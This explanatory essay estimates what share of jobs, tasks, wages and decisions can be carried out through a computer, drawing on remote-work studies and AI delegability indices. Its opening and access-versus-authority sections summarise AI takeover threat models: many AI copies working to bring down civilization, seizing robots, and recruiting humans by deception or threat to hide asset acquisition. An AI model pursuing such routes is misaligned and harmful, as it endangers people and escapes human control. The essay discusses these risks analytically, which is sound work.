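# How much economic and political activity can be carried out through a computer

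## What does it mean to do something through a computer?

A person with a computer and a network connection can write a contract, pay a supplier, teach a class, order a tonne of steel and file a tax return without leaving the room, but cannot lay a pipe or wash a patient from there. How much economic and political activity people could do this way became a practical question in 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic closed workplaces and economists tried to estimate how many people could work from home. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) have since used the same data to consider what work an AI system without a body could do.

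A *digitally confined AI* is an AI system that can act only through software, network connections and messages to people. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, imagines an advanced one in *The Adolescence of Technology*. It has "all the interfaces available to a human working virtually", which he lists as text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. It can order materials, direct experiments, give instructions to people, and control existing robots and laboratory equipment that a computer runs.

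Digital confinement therefore limits the means an AI can use, not the effects it can have. A digitally confined AI can send an email that leads a contractor to dig a trench. It can operate a robot arm only if the arm is connected to a network.

### The dispute over a missing body

AI systems have advanced much faster at writing software and doing research than at moving around in the physical world. It is an open question whether autonomy in software and research alone is enough to make an AI dangerous. One intuition is that a system without a body can do only limited harm or good, because people still run the power stations, factories and farms. The opposite intuition is that lacking a body is only a small limitation, because most leverage over society is already exercised through software and through messages between people who never meet.

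In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, argues that practical barriers make everything in the physical world slower than software. He once visited a university campus where small wheeled robots delivered lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger but the robots were still not everywhere, although he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. This is decent evidence about how slowly machines replace people in physical work, but it tells us much less about what an AI could do by directing people. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society of willing people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He doubts that people would put up with it, so the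 disagreement is partly about whether people would obey an AI, which evidence about robotics can't settle.

Holden Karnofsky makes the opposite case in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagines several hundred million copies of an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. He argues that we ought to worry if a population of highly skilled humans on another planet set out to bring down civilization using only the Internet, and that a large set of AIs without bodies should worry us for the same reason. The comparison depends heavily on the number of copies and the assumption that they cooperate. It also depends on how much of the world they could affect through the Internet, which is an empirical question.

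Amodei calls the lack of a body the best possible counterargument to his own worries about a hostile AI. He answers that such a system could take over existing robotic infrastructure or speed up the design of new robots. He adds that physical presence may not be necessary, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. This last reply is the relevant one for a digitally confined AI in the near term, because it does not depend on better robots.

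The economist Noah Smith has moved between the two intuitions. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he recalls arguing in 2023 that language models could only talk to people, and so could destroy humanity only by persuading people to destroy themselves or by teaching them how. He now thinks he overlooked that code is also a language, and that a system that writes and runs code can do much more than talk. Yet he still expects that for years AI will need humans to act for it in the physical world.

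"Dangerous" can refer to very different thresholds here. Ajeya Cotra, Lee's opponent in the conversation, is a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes about a self-sufficient AI population, one that could go on copying itself if every human died. That would require mines, chip factories, power stations and robots to run them. An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy itself. But Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could take and keep control of the world while they still depended on people for key physical tasks. Lee's delivery robots are strong evidence against early self-sufficiency but only weak evidence against early control.

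### Four questions about one radiologist

People often treat four questions as one: whether someone can do an activity remotely, whether anyone does, whether an AI can do it, and whether doing it gives power over others. The answers can be very different for the same job, as they are for radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans.

Scans are digital files, so a radiologist with a good screen and a secure connection can read them from almost anywhere. Many radiologists also guide a needle into a patient to take a tissue sample, which they can't do from home. So reading scans can be done remotely, but the whole job may not be. In the strict sense, a *job feasible from home* is one where a person could do every essential duty at home, whether or not anyone does.

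Where radiologists work depends on their employers. A hospital may want them in the building so that surgeons can discuss scans with them, or because it has always had them there. During the pandemic, many occupations changed how they worked within weeks, without new technology, partly because people accepted a different standard of service. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI, gives the example of doctors who replaced clinic visits with telehealth, which may have made care worse in ways that official output statistics missed. Whether an activity can be done remotely therefore depends on how much loss of quality people will tolerate.

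Whether an AI can do the work is a separate question with two parts. *Exposure* is the degree to which AI could speed up a task that a human still performs. *Delegability* is the degree to which a worker could hand the task over to an AI agent, in part or in full. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) rates the tasks of nearly all occupations for delegability to agents with "no body and no robotics". In its radiology example, exposure is high because a language model can make a radiologist much quicker at writing reports, but delegability is low because a licensed radiologist still has to read the images and sign. The opposite example is the bookkeeper's job of checking a bank statement against a ledger. A model that could only converse saved little time on this task, but an agent with access to both systems does all of it.

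Their radiology example doesn't quite fit their own rules. They tell raters to judge what is technically feasible and ignore what the law allows, yet the legally required signature still lowers the task's rating. They also find that delegability and exposure rank whole occupations in nearly the same order, so the distinction is more useful for explaining what keeps a particular task from being delegated than for showing which occupations AI affects most.

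*Leverage* is the power to change what other people and institutions do, as distinct from the amount of work one performs. The radiologist's report changes what one surgeon does about one patient. Setting the rule by which the hospital's software decides whose scan a doctor sees first may take only an afternoon, and it affects every patient in the queue. Noahpinion gives an extreme example: nearly all agricultural machinery in rich countries now runs on software, and whoever could push a malicious update to it could stop the harvest, although writing that software is a tiny part of the labour that goes into food. Smith does not rank this near the top of his fears, because he expects many competing AI systems and thinks people could use one to repair the damage done by another. The example still shows that working hours are a poor guide to leverage.

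### Access and authority

The radiologist's signature illustrates the difference between access and authority, which applies to nearly everything people do by computer. *Access* is the technical ability to read or change a system, and *authority* is the recognised right to do so, which makes the change stand. A program with access to the hospital's records could write a diagnosis into a patient's file, but unless a licensed doctor had signed it, the hospital would strike out the entry on discovering its source.

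Access and authority can exist separately. A thief with a stolen password has access to a company's payroll but no authority over it, and the bank may reverse the payments. The executor of a will has authority over the dead person's savings but may wait weeks for the bank to grant access. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño include a similar pair among four barriers that keep people from handing a task to an agent. Their accountability barrier covers tasks that a human must perform or sign because of law, licence or liability. Their access barrier covers systems, data and places that an agent would not normally reach. The other two are the physical barrier, where a task requires being present or handling objects, and the trust barrier, where it depends on care or persuasion in person.

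The need for authority protects against some changes more than others. A forged diagnosis, a false land title or an unauthorised bank transfer works only while other people treat it as valid, and they can stop. But no one can reverse the deletion of files that have no backup, or the damage done when a harvester fails in the one dry week of August. Anyone who lacks authority can also find a person who has it. Cold Takes describes AI systems that recruit human allies, by payment, deception or threat, to rent servers and buy property. On paper the property would belong to the humans, and the authorities would have trouble seeing anything wrong.

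### Occupations and tasks in O*NET

Most attempts to measure what can be done through a computer start from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a free public database of occupations. The US Department of Labor sponsors it, and the North Carolina Department of Commerce develops it under a grant. In O*NET, an *occupation* is a category of work, such as radiologist, and a *job* is one person's position within that category. O*NET lists 1,016 occupations and has detailed data on 923 of them.

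A *task* is a short written statement of something that people in the occupation do, such as writing up the findings from a scan. The database has more than 19,000 tasks. Analysts link them to about 2,000 detailed work activities, which they group into 325 intermediate activities and then 41 general ones, so that researchers can compare tasks across occupations that describe them differently. Workers and occupational experts rate how important and how frequent each task is. Another part of the database, Work Context, describes working conditions, including how often people use email or work outdoors.

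These data have three limits as a measure of remote work. First, the ratings can be out of date. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release brought new task ratings for 205 occupations, and the others kept the ratings they had. Second, the database describes American work and does not count how many people hold each job, so researchers take employment figures from elsewhere and, for other countries, translate between classifications. Third, and most awkwardly, no question in the database has directly covered whether people can do a job from home, so researchers have had to infer this from the Work Context questions or the wording of the tasks. A revision described in September 2026 will add remote work to the Work Context measures in a future release.

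### Why the shares differ

The share of work that can be done through a computer depends heavily on the unit used to measure work. Suppose a clinic employs a radiologist on $300,000 a year, two radiographers on $75,000 each and a bookkeeper on $50,000. The radiologist spends 80 percent of her hours reading scans and the rest taking tissue samples. The radiographers position patients and run the scanner, and spend 10 percent of their hours on records. The bookkeeper works entirely on a computer. Suppose also that a database lists five tasks for each occupation, and that four of the radiologist's tasks, one of the radiographers' and all five of the bookkeeper's need only a computer.

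| Unit | Share a computer reaches | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 25% | Only the bookkeeper could do every duty from home |
| Tasks | 67% | Ten of the fifteen listed tasks, each with equal weight |
| Hours | 50% | Two full-time workers' worth of hours out of four |
| Wages, by whole job | 10% | The bookkeeper's pay alone |
| Wages, by hours | 61% | The radiologist's screen time is expensive |
| Payments | Close to 100% | Patients and insurers pay electronically |
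| Output | None, or most of it | No scan happens without a patient in the machine, yet most of the pay goes to screen work |
| Decisions | Every diagnosis | The doctor makes each one at a screen, though she needs a licence to do so |

Every row describes the same clinic. The count of jobs is strict because a single bedside duty disqualifies a whole job. If a colleague elsewhere took over the tissue samples, the share of jobs would rise from 25 to 50 percent, and the share of wages, counted by whole job, would rise from 10 to 70 percent. The count of tasks gives small occupations too much weight because it lists a radiographer's tasks once, however many radiographers there are. It also gives a five-minute task the same weight as one that fills the day. Researchers can correct for some of this by weighting tasks by importance and frequency, as Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño do.

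The same effect appears in published estimates. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home. Epoch AI had a language model label every O*NET task and classed a similar share, about 34 percent, as remote, but all five of the most important tasks were remote in only about 13 percent of occupations. Epoch AI attributes the gap to the studies' different purposes, since the first concerned what people could manage from home in an emergency and its own concerned what software agents might soon take over. The different units probably contribute too, because a count of occupations gives a tiny occupation the same weight as one that employs a million people.

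Output, payments and decisions raise harder problems than weighting. The output of computer work can mean the value it adds or the amount that would still be produced if all other work stopped. In the clinic, the first is most of the output and the second is zero. Payments can be counted by number or by value, which can give very different results, since a single transfer between banks may exceed what a whole town spends on shopping in a year. Decisions have no accepted unit. A simple count would give a parking permit the same weight as a change in a central bank's interest rate, and O*NET, which describes what workers do, doesn't measure how many other people must act differently because of a decision.

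## How many jobs, and what share of wages, could be done from home?

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated in the first weeks of the pandemic that 37 percent of US jobs could be done from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46 percent of US wages. The journal version, published that July, has the same two figures. Many studies of remote work start from the 37 percent estimate. Some papers quote 34 percent instead, including *The short-term economic consequences of COVID-19*, which probably took the number from an earlier draft.

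O*NET had no question about working from home, so the two economists searched two of its surveys for answers that clearly rule out doing the whole job at home. One such answer was enough to exclude an occupation.

Seven of the conditions come from the Work Context survey. An occupation fails if its average respondent uses email less than once a month, or spends most of the time walking or running, or wearing protective or safety equipment. It also fails if the average respondent deals with violent people, is exposed to disease or infection, or risks minor burns, cuts, bites or stings at least once a week, or if most respondents work outdoors every day.

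Eight more criteria come from a survey on general work activities, in which workers rate how important each activity is to their job. An occupation doesn't count as possible to do from home if any of these is very important: general physical activity, handling and moving objects, controlling machines other than computers and vehicles, operating vehicles or mechanized equipment, working directly with the public, repairing mechanical equipment, repairing electronic equipment, or inspecting equipment, structures or materials.

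An occupation that survives all fifteen conditions scores 1, and any other scores 0. Dingel and Neiman then match the scores with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics on how many people work in each occupation and what they earn. If *f* is an occupation's score, *N* the number of people in it and *w* their average wage, the two results are

share of jobs = Σ(*f* × *N*) / Σ*N*

share of wages = Σ(*f* × *N* × *w*) / Σ(*N* × *w*)

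where the sums run over all occupations. The second formula assumes that people in every occupation work the same number of hours. If people in shops and restaurants work shorter hours than people in offices, as seems likely, the true wage share is somewhat above 46 percent.

### Is 37 percent an upper bound?

Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound, because they looked only for features that clearly rule out working from home and ignored many that would make it difficult. People actually worked from home far less than that at the time. On an average day in 2018, less than a quarter of full-time US workers did any work at home, and those who did typically spent well under half their working hours there.

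Workers' own estimates from before the pandemic seem even further from the 37 percent figure. Dingel and Neiman cite a review by Mas and Pallais in which the median worker thought only 6 percent of their job could be done from home. Both figures can be right. If 37 percent of people could do everything from home and most of the rest could do almost nothing, the median worker would be among the rest. The median is therefore a poor check on the total, but it is a reminder that almost no part of many jobs can be done remotely.

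The two economists ran a better check themselves. Each scored every occupation 0, 0.5 or 1 by judgment alone, and they averaged their scores. They agreed in about 85 percent of cases. By this method, people could do about 32 percent of US jobs almost entirely from home, and those jobs accounted for 42 percent of wages. These totals are close to the economists' original estimates, but the shares within groups of occupations sometimes differ a good deal.

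| Occupation group | Share feasible from home, by O*NET answers | Share feasible from home, by the economists' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 100% | 100% |
| Education, training and library | 98% | 85% |
| Legal | 97% | 84% |
| Management | 87% | 84% |
| Office and administrative support | 65% | 51% |
| Architecture and engineering | 61% | 88% |
| Life, physical and social science | 54% | 36% |
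| Sales | 28% | 21% |
| Personal care and service | 26% | 0% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5% | 6% |
| Construction and extraction | 0% | 0% |

The two methods give opposite answers for 23 occupations. The survey answers classify fifteen of them as possible to do at home, although the economists thought they weren't. These include childcare workers, ushers, couriers and mail clerks. Childcare workers pass because no condition on the list covers having to be in the room with a child. The survey answers exclude the other eight, which the economists thought people could do at home, including travel agents, telephone operators, fundraisers and tax examiners. Travel agents probably fail because working with the public is very important to their job, although they can do much of that work by telephone.

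The 37 percent figure isn't a strict ceiling, because eight occupations were wrongly excluded. It is still probably too high for ordinary times, since more occupations were wrongly included than wrongly excluded, and the economists' own judgment gave a lower total.

How teachers are classified matters more than any of these. The survey answers classify 98 percent of the 8.8 million US teachers as able to work from home, which Dingel and Neiman thought sensible when so many schools were teaching remotely. Counting those jobs as impossible at home would lower the total by about six percentage points, to 31 percent, which is more than the gap between the two methods. (The difference was five points in Dingel and Neiman's earlier summary for economists.) The survey answers can't show which classification is right, because that depends on whether teaching over video counts as doing the job or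 only as an emergency substitute for it.

The World Bank economists Hatayama, Viollaz and Winkler (2020), in *Jobs' Amenability to Working from Home*, object to the elimination rule. They argue that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and that people can often keep working from home, though less well than usual. Craft workers who handle objects all day can sell them online, and repairers can take portable things home. They also see no clear way to choose how many conditions to use. Each added condition can exclude more occupations but can never bring one back, so a researcher who uses twenty conditions will find fewer jobs feasible from home than one who uses five, even if they agree about every job. Partly for this reason, later researchers have counted tasks instead of whole jobs.

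### Cities and industries

The share of jobs that could be done from home varies greatly with the local mix of jobs. It is 51 percent in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, and 50 percent in Washington, DC, but 29 percent in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and 28 percent in the Fort Myers area of Florida. These jobs account for 66 percent of wages in San Jose and 34 percent in the Fort Myers area.

The share of jobs that could be done from home varies even more by industry. It is 80 percent in professional, scientific and technical services, 76 percent in finance and insurance, 14 percent in retail, 8 percent in agriculture, and 4 percent in hotels and restaurants. These are shares of jobs, so a restaurant chain that takes its orders, pays its suppliers and schedules its cooks online may still have almost no jobs that can be done from home.

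### Why do US data mislead about poorer countries?

To extend their estimate to 85 other countries, Dingel and Neiman combined their scores for US occupations with employment figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO). The US and the ILO classify occupations differently, so where one US occupation matched several international ones, they divided its US workers among them in proportion to how many people each employed in the country concerned. For example, if a US occupation had 100 workers and matched two international ones with 3,000 and 1,000 workers in that country, they assigned 75 to the larger and 25 to the smaller.

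The resulting share is below 25 percent in Mexico and Turkey and above 40 percent in Sweden and the United Kingdom. It generally rises with income per person. Because the ILO figures weight occupations differently, the share for the United States is 41 percent in this comparison, rather than 37 percent.

This method accounts for differences in which jobs people hold, but it assumes that a clerk in Ghana does the same tasks as a clerk in Ohio. Fernando Saltiel tested this assumption using the Skills Toward Employability and Productivity (STEP) survey, which asked workers in ten low- and middle-income economies about their own tasks. Following the elimination approach, he found that between 5 and 23 percent of jobs in each economy could be done from home, and 13 percent overall according to the Economics Observatory. He estimated about 5 percent for Ghana and 9 percent for Laos, while the US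 scores imply 14 and 21 percent. For Bolivia, Georgia and Macedonia, the two methods differ by only a few points. Some of the gap may come from the data, since STEP surveyed only urban workers and dates from 2012 and 2013.

*Working from Home in Developing Countries* (Gottlieb, Grobovšek and colleagues, 2021), which replaced Saltiel's paper, makes the comparison more carefully. It excludes any worker who repairs electronic equipment, operates heavy machinery, has a physically demanding job, depends heavily on contact with customers, or does not use email at work. That leaves only 9.3 percent of workers. It also applies equivalent exclusions to O*NET, and the American data give a higher share in 93 percent of occupations, so the same job title tends to involve less computer work in a poorer country. The email condition may be too strict for data this old, but requiring computer use at work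 instead raises the total only to 12.9 percent.

The low figure also fits how many people worked remotely during the pandemic. In the second quarter of 2020, under severe restrictions, about 13 percent of urban workers in Brazil and 11 percent in Costa Rica worked from home. Predictions from the STEP data were close for some occupations too. They implied that 16.4 percent of sales agents and brokers could work from home, and in Costa Rica 15.5 percent did.

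Some people who work from home, such as many family farmers, don't do their work on a computer. *Working from Home across Countries* (Gottlieb, Grobovšek and Poschke, 2020) applied Dingel and Neiman's scores to surveys from 57 countries. It found that 14.7 percent of workers in low-income countries, urban and rural combined, could work from home, against 34.7 percent in high-income countries. But a farmer who lives beside her field already works from home. Counting all farmers as home workers raised the share to 64.3 percent in low-income countries and 37.5 percent in high-income countries.

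For a lockdown, the higher figure may be the right one, because a family hoeing its own plot meets few strangers. For a digitally confined AI it is clearly wrong, because an AI can't hoe a field through a network. *Lockdown Accounting* (2020), by the same team of Gottlieb, Grobovšek and colleagues, shows this distinction again in the STEP data. It classed 45 percent of urban jobs as doable from home under a rule that required email use only of workers who depend on customers, and 8.8 percent under a rule that required it of everyone. Someone who sews clothes at home, for example, is a home worker whom software could not replace. The looser rule counted 30 percent of craft workers as able to work from home, and the strict rule of the 2021 paper counted only about 1 percent.

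### Which jobs could move abroad?

Economists asked a related question before the pandemic, when people worried that employers would use the internet to move office work to countries with lower wages. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, Blinder (2007) ranked more than 800 US occupations by how easily someone abroad could do the work and deliver it, physically or electronically. He estimated that 22 to 29 percent of US jobs were potentially offshorable or would become so within a decade or two, but he did not estimate how many would move abroad.

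Estimates of the share of US jobs that could be moved offshore vary because definitions differ, as with estimates for home working. In a later article, Blinder reported 22.2 percent under a conservative definition, 25.6 percent under a moderate one and 29.0 percent under an aggressive one. Other researchers' estimates ran from 11 to 38 percent. The 38 percent came from Jensen and Kletzer, who based it on how geographically concentrated occupations are within the United States. If an occupation is concentrated in a few places, its workers must be selling to customers elsewhere, which suggests that distance is no great obstacle.

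Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, surveyed workers about their jobs. By every measure they used, roughly 25 percent of jobs were offshorable, meaning the work could be done from abroad. Their three preferred measures agreed 70 to 80 percent of the time. They also found that routine work was no more offshorable than other work.

Offshorable jobs and jobs that can be done from home overlap only partly. An employer can move a textile factory abroad, but its workers can't do their jobs from home. An American lawyer can draft a will at home, but a lawyer abroad without a US licence can't take over the client. This is another case of access without authority, and it would also stop software from taking over the client.

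The Economic Innovation Group's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2023) compared Blinder's offshorability scores with later employment and found that the jobs he ranked as most at risk were not associated with greater job loss, but were increasingly associated with remote work. His ranking identified work that could be done at a distance, and employers mostly used that flexibility to let people work from home rather than to move the jobs abroad.

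The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group that put the offshorable share at 18 to 22 percent, argued that the possibility of hiring abroad can hold down wage growth even in jobs that stay, because it gives employers a larger supply of workers. This mechanism is sensible and would apply equally to software that could do the work. However, Blinder and Krueger found no systematic effect of offshorability on wages or layoffs, so the pressure was either weak or too slow to show up in their survey.

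### Worker surveys and later estimates

A survey of workers gave a total close to Dingel and Neiman's. In spring 2020, roughly 40 percent of the workers Adams-Prassl and colleagues surveyed in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said they could work remotely, according to a VoxEU article by Gottlieb and his co-authors. *Who and how many can work from home?* estimates that people could do 38 percent of Norwegian jobs at home in 2019, with a lower bound of 24 percent and an upper bound of 51 percent. Its estimate is based on online workers who read task descriptions and judged which occupations people could do at home.

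The agreement around 40 percent is encouraging, but the estimates differ a great deal on individual workers. Adams-Prassl and colleagues found that people in the same occupation and industry vary considerably in how much of their work they can do from home. In the STEP data, detailed occupation, country, education, age, sex and self-employment together account for only about a fifth of the variation in whether a worker passes the test. An occupational score can therefore give roughly the right national total while misclassifying many workers. Job postings have shown that it is also a weak guide to what employers later offered.

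Researchers still infer from job titles whether work can be done remotely. *Mental health outcomes among United States remote-eligible working adults post COVID-19*, published in 2026 with survey data from 2023, treats everyone in six broad occupational groups as eligible: computer, business and financial, legal, management, education, and media. These groups scored highest in Dingel and Neiman's classification. The study adopts this division without testing it, so it doesn't show that the 2020 figure still holds. Re-estimating that figure properly will be easier once O*NET has collected answers to its planned question on remote work, because researchers will no longer have to infer whether a job can be done remotely from answers about burns and outdoor work.

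### Why do these jobs pay more?

If the 37 percent of jobs that can be done from home account for 46 percent of wages, they pay about 45 percent more on average than other jobs. The economists themselves judged that 32 percent of jobs, accounting for 42 percent of wages, could be done from home, which makes the difference about 54 percent.

Most of the higher pay in jobs that can be done from home probably reflects who holds them. Jobs in computing, law, finance and management mostly require long schooling and pay accordingly, while cooking, cleaning and farm work pay little and must be done in person. Mongey and Weinberg, who applied Dingel and Neiman's classification to US workers, found that those who could not work from home were less likely to have a college degree and more likely to have low incomes. In the STEP towns, 14.8 percent of people who had finished high school could work from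 home, against 1.4 percent of those who had not. Blinder and Krueger's results fit this explanation. More educated workers held somewhat more offshorable jobs, but offshorability itself had no systematic effect on pay.

Jobs that can be done from home do not always pay more. Many doctors and nurses earn well, but only 5 percent of the jobs in their occupational group can be done from home. In educational services, 83 percent of jobs can be done from home, but they account for only 71 percent of wages.

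The wage share covers only what employers pay workers, and a large part of national income goes instead to the owners of capital as profit, interest and rent. If pay makes up 60 percent of a country's income, then 46 percent of pay is about 28 percent of income, and the classification gives no way to divide the 40 percent that goes to capital. That part may not divide in the same proportion. A power station and a software company may each earn large profits with few staff, and we can learn little about what produces those profits from the share of their jobs that can be done from home.

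The wage share also doesn't measure how much would still be produced if only the jobs that can be done from home continued. Dingel and Neiman warn against using it this way because people may be more or less productive at home, and because these jobs often depend on jobs that can't be done there.

The share of wages that could be earned from home does not measure control over capital. People in management and finance decide where much of it goes, and most of their jobs can be done from home. A fund manager's salary counts towards the 46 percent, but the fund's returns do not, although she can buy and sell everything in it from her desk.

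## What share of tasks and working time needs only a computer?

Suppose a town has 100 workers, of whom 20 are accountants, 30 are nurses and 50 are warehouse staff. The accountants spend 90 percent of their hours on digital tasks, which need only a computer and a network connection. The nurses spend 30 percent of their hours on them and the warehouse staff 10 percent. Everyone works the same hours. Compared with warehouse staff, nurses earn 1.5 times as much and accountants earn twice as much.

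| | Accountants | Nurses | Warehouse staff | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Digital share of hours | 90% | 30% | 10% | 32% |
| Total wages | 40 | 45 | 50 | 135 |
| Wages for digital hours | 36 | 13.5 | 5 | 54.5 |

If a job counts as digital when at least 90 percent of its hours are digital, only the accountants' jobs qualify. They account for 20 percent of all jobs and 30 percent of all wages. If we count hours instead, digital work accounts for 32 percent of working time and 40 percent of wages. We calculate these shares by time with Dingel and Neiman's two formulas, replacing their score of 0 or 1 with *d*, the digital share of an occupation's hours.

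Out of every 100 hours worked in the town, nurses and warehouse staff spend 14 on digital tasks, and the count of digital jobs leaves out all of them. The count also wrongly includes 2 hours that accountants spend on other work, such as checking a client's stockroom. The result depends on the cut-off for calling a job digital. At 95 percent, no job in the town is digital, while at 30 percent, half of them are, and these earn 63 percent of wages. The share of hours spent on digital tasks is 32 percent whatever the cut-off.

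Counting hours requires knowing *d* for each occupation, but O*NET does not record how long tasks take. Researchers have therefore either counted tasks or estimated the hours.

### Counting remote tasks

Epoch AI estimates that 34 percent of tasks are remote. This is a simple count of the labels assigned by GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. A task counted as remote if a person could do it entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. Epoch AI then used the 34 percent as the starting point for a model of economic growth.

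The five most important tasks were all remote in 13 percent of occupations, and the top three were all remote in 18 percent. If remote tasks were scattered at random, less than 0.5 percent of occupations would have all five remote, and about 4 percent would have all three. So remote tasks cluster in certain occupations.

Most remote tasks, however, are in other occupations. If every occupation had the same number of listed tasks, and every task in that 13 percent of occupations were remote, those occupations would supply only 13 of the 34 percentage points. The other 21 would come from occupations in which at least one central task needs a body. An AI that can act only through a computer could therefore do many tasks in jobs that no one could do entirely from home.

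Epoch AI's 13 percent is much lower than Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent of jobs, and the two studies' different purposes and weights explain only part of the gap. Another reason is that Dingel and Neiman count an occupation as feasible from home unless a survey answer rules it out, whereas the top-five rule excludes an occupation unless every central task passes. Childcare workers pass the survey rule but would fail the top-five rule if the labeller recognised that the work must be done in person.

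Epoch AI's author checked only a small random selection of the labels and thought they seemed accurate, but the essay gives no error rate. GPT-4o's age matters less here than it would in a study of what AI can do, because whether a task needs a body changes slowly. A greater concern is that a different labeller might have classified the tasks differently.

### From exposure to delegability

*GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024) is the usual starting point for estimating which tasks AI can help with, whether or not they can be done remotely. It calls a task exposed if a language model, alone or with software built on it, would at least halve the time the task takes without lowering quality. Human annotators and GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, applied this test to the tasks in O*NET.

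The ILO published a more recent exposure index in 2025. Language models scored tasks, and the ILO checked the scores against a survey and expert reviews. The index uses the international classification of occupations, so researchers can combine it with employment figures from most countries without converting from American categories.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño turned their ratings of delegability into the Agent Delegability Index, which they describe in a preprint from October 2026. Two models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated all 18,796 O*NET tasks separately. They placed each task at one of four levels:

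1. No meaningful role: an agent can neither do nor noticeably speed up any substantial part of the task.
2. Augmentation: a person does the task, with an AI helping step by step.
3. Partial delegation: given a goal, an agent can complete substantial parts of the task, but a person must still do at least one essential step or check the work.
4. Full delegation: an agent can do the whole task as well as a competent worker would, and the person only assigns it and accepts the result.

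The models also recorded which of four barriers (physical, accountability, trust and access) applied to each task, and more than one could apply. Their ratings of the level differed on about a third of tasks, and in those cases the lower one was used. On this basis, 26 percent of tasks have no meaningful role for an agent, 24 percent allow augmentation, 48 percent allow partial delegation and 2.4 percent allow full delegation.

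To calculate a worldwide figure, the two researchers weighted each task by its importance multiplied by its frequency, then scaled the weights to sum to 1 within each occupation. An occupation's score is the total weight of its tasks at the two highest levels. The researchers then averaged the scores using employment figures from 146 countries with 2.3 billion workers.

By this measure, 35.2 percent of "task time" in world employment is at least partly delegable, and 2.5 percent is fully delegable. "Task time" here means importance times frequency, which is not a measure of hours. The 35.2 percent also includes the full weight of a task even if an agent could do only half of it. A variant of the index avoids this by using the models' estimates of how much of each task's working time an agent could take over, and gives 29.5 percent.

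| Occupation group | At least partly delegable | Main barrier, and the share of task weight it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 82% | Access, 74% |
| Clerical support | 78% | Access, 64–74% |
| Professionals | 70% | Access, 64% |
| Technicians | 64% | Access, 64–74% |
| Service and sales | 40% | Physical, 72% |
| Plant and machine operators | 18% | Physical, 86% |
| Skilled agriculture | 17% | Physical, 90% |
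| Craft and related trades | 17% | Physical, 88% |
| Elementary occupations, such as labouring | 12% | Physical, 94% |

In office work, the most common barrier is access. An employer can remove much of it by giving an agent an account, but can't remove the physical barrier that way. Accountability is a barrier for 45 percent of professionals' task weight but only 11 percent of clerical workers', which is one reason full delegation is most common in clerical work. Managers score highest on partial delegation but have almost no fully delegable work, because the models mostly left the decision with a person.

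A task can be partly delegable even if it needs more than a computer. In elementary occupations, 94 percent of the task weight has a physical barrier, yet 12 percent is at least partly delegable, so some of the delegable work must belong to tasks that at least one of the models rated as needing a body. Inspecting a boiler and writing up the result might be an example, since an agent could do the writing. A task can also need only a computer but be hard to delegate, as when a lawyer negotiates a settlement by video but the other side wants to deal with a person.

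Full delegation was most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Very short tasks are often part of physical or personal work, and long ones usually include at least one step that needs a human. The models estimated both the task times and the delegation levels, so these results are model judgments, not measurements of real work. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a similar pattern from actual use, with its Claude models succeeding less often on tasks that would take a human longer.

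### How much depends on the rater?

The 35.2 percent figure has a 95 percent interval of 33.9 to 36.7, but this covers only the uncertainty from which tasks O*NET happens to list. The choice of model changes the estimate much more. With the same instructions and tasks, Sonnet's ratings alone give 35.3 percent and Haiku's alone give 51.4 percent. The published figure is close to Sonnet's because it always uses the lower of the two ratings.

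The ratings also depended on the prompt. The researchers had Sonnet rate a sample of 1,500 tasks again after telling it that it was a coding agent with tools, and the share of tasks it rated at least partly delegable rose from 38 to 57 percent.

A group of students led by one of the paper's two authors rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their ratings agreed with the models' joint rating at 0.85, which is high. Sonnet agreed with the students equally well under the neutral instructions but much less well (0.61) when told that it was an agent, which is a good reason to prefer the lower estimate. However, the researchers did not record which student rated which task, so the students' agreement with one another can't be measured. The check was also not independent, because a co-author led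 the group.

The students also rated more tasks as fully delegable than the models did. They put 50 of the 300 tasks at the highest level, and the models had rated 42 of those as only partly delegable. They disagreed mostly about whether someone still needs to check the result, and the 2.5 percent figure depends heavily on the answer. If people stopped checking agents' work on routine tasks, the fully delegable share would be much larger even if the agents didn't improve.

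### Rich and poor countries

The share of work that is at least partly delegable is 22.5 percent in low-income countries and 48.7 percent in high-income ones. By country, it ranges from 15 percent in Burundi to 64 percent in Singapore, with India at 28 percent and the United States at 52 percent. When one country has twice the income per person of another, its share is on average about five percentage points higher.

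The index, like Dingel and Neiman's international estimate, assumes that each job involves the same tasks in every country as in the United States, so the differences between countries come entirely from their mix of jobs. Low-income countries have more farmers and labourers and fewer clerks and managers. Gottlieb and colleagues found that the same job involves less computer work in poorer countries, so the true figure for low-income countries is probably below 22.5 percent.

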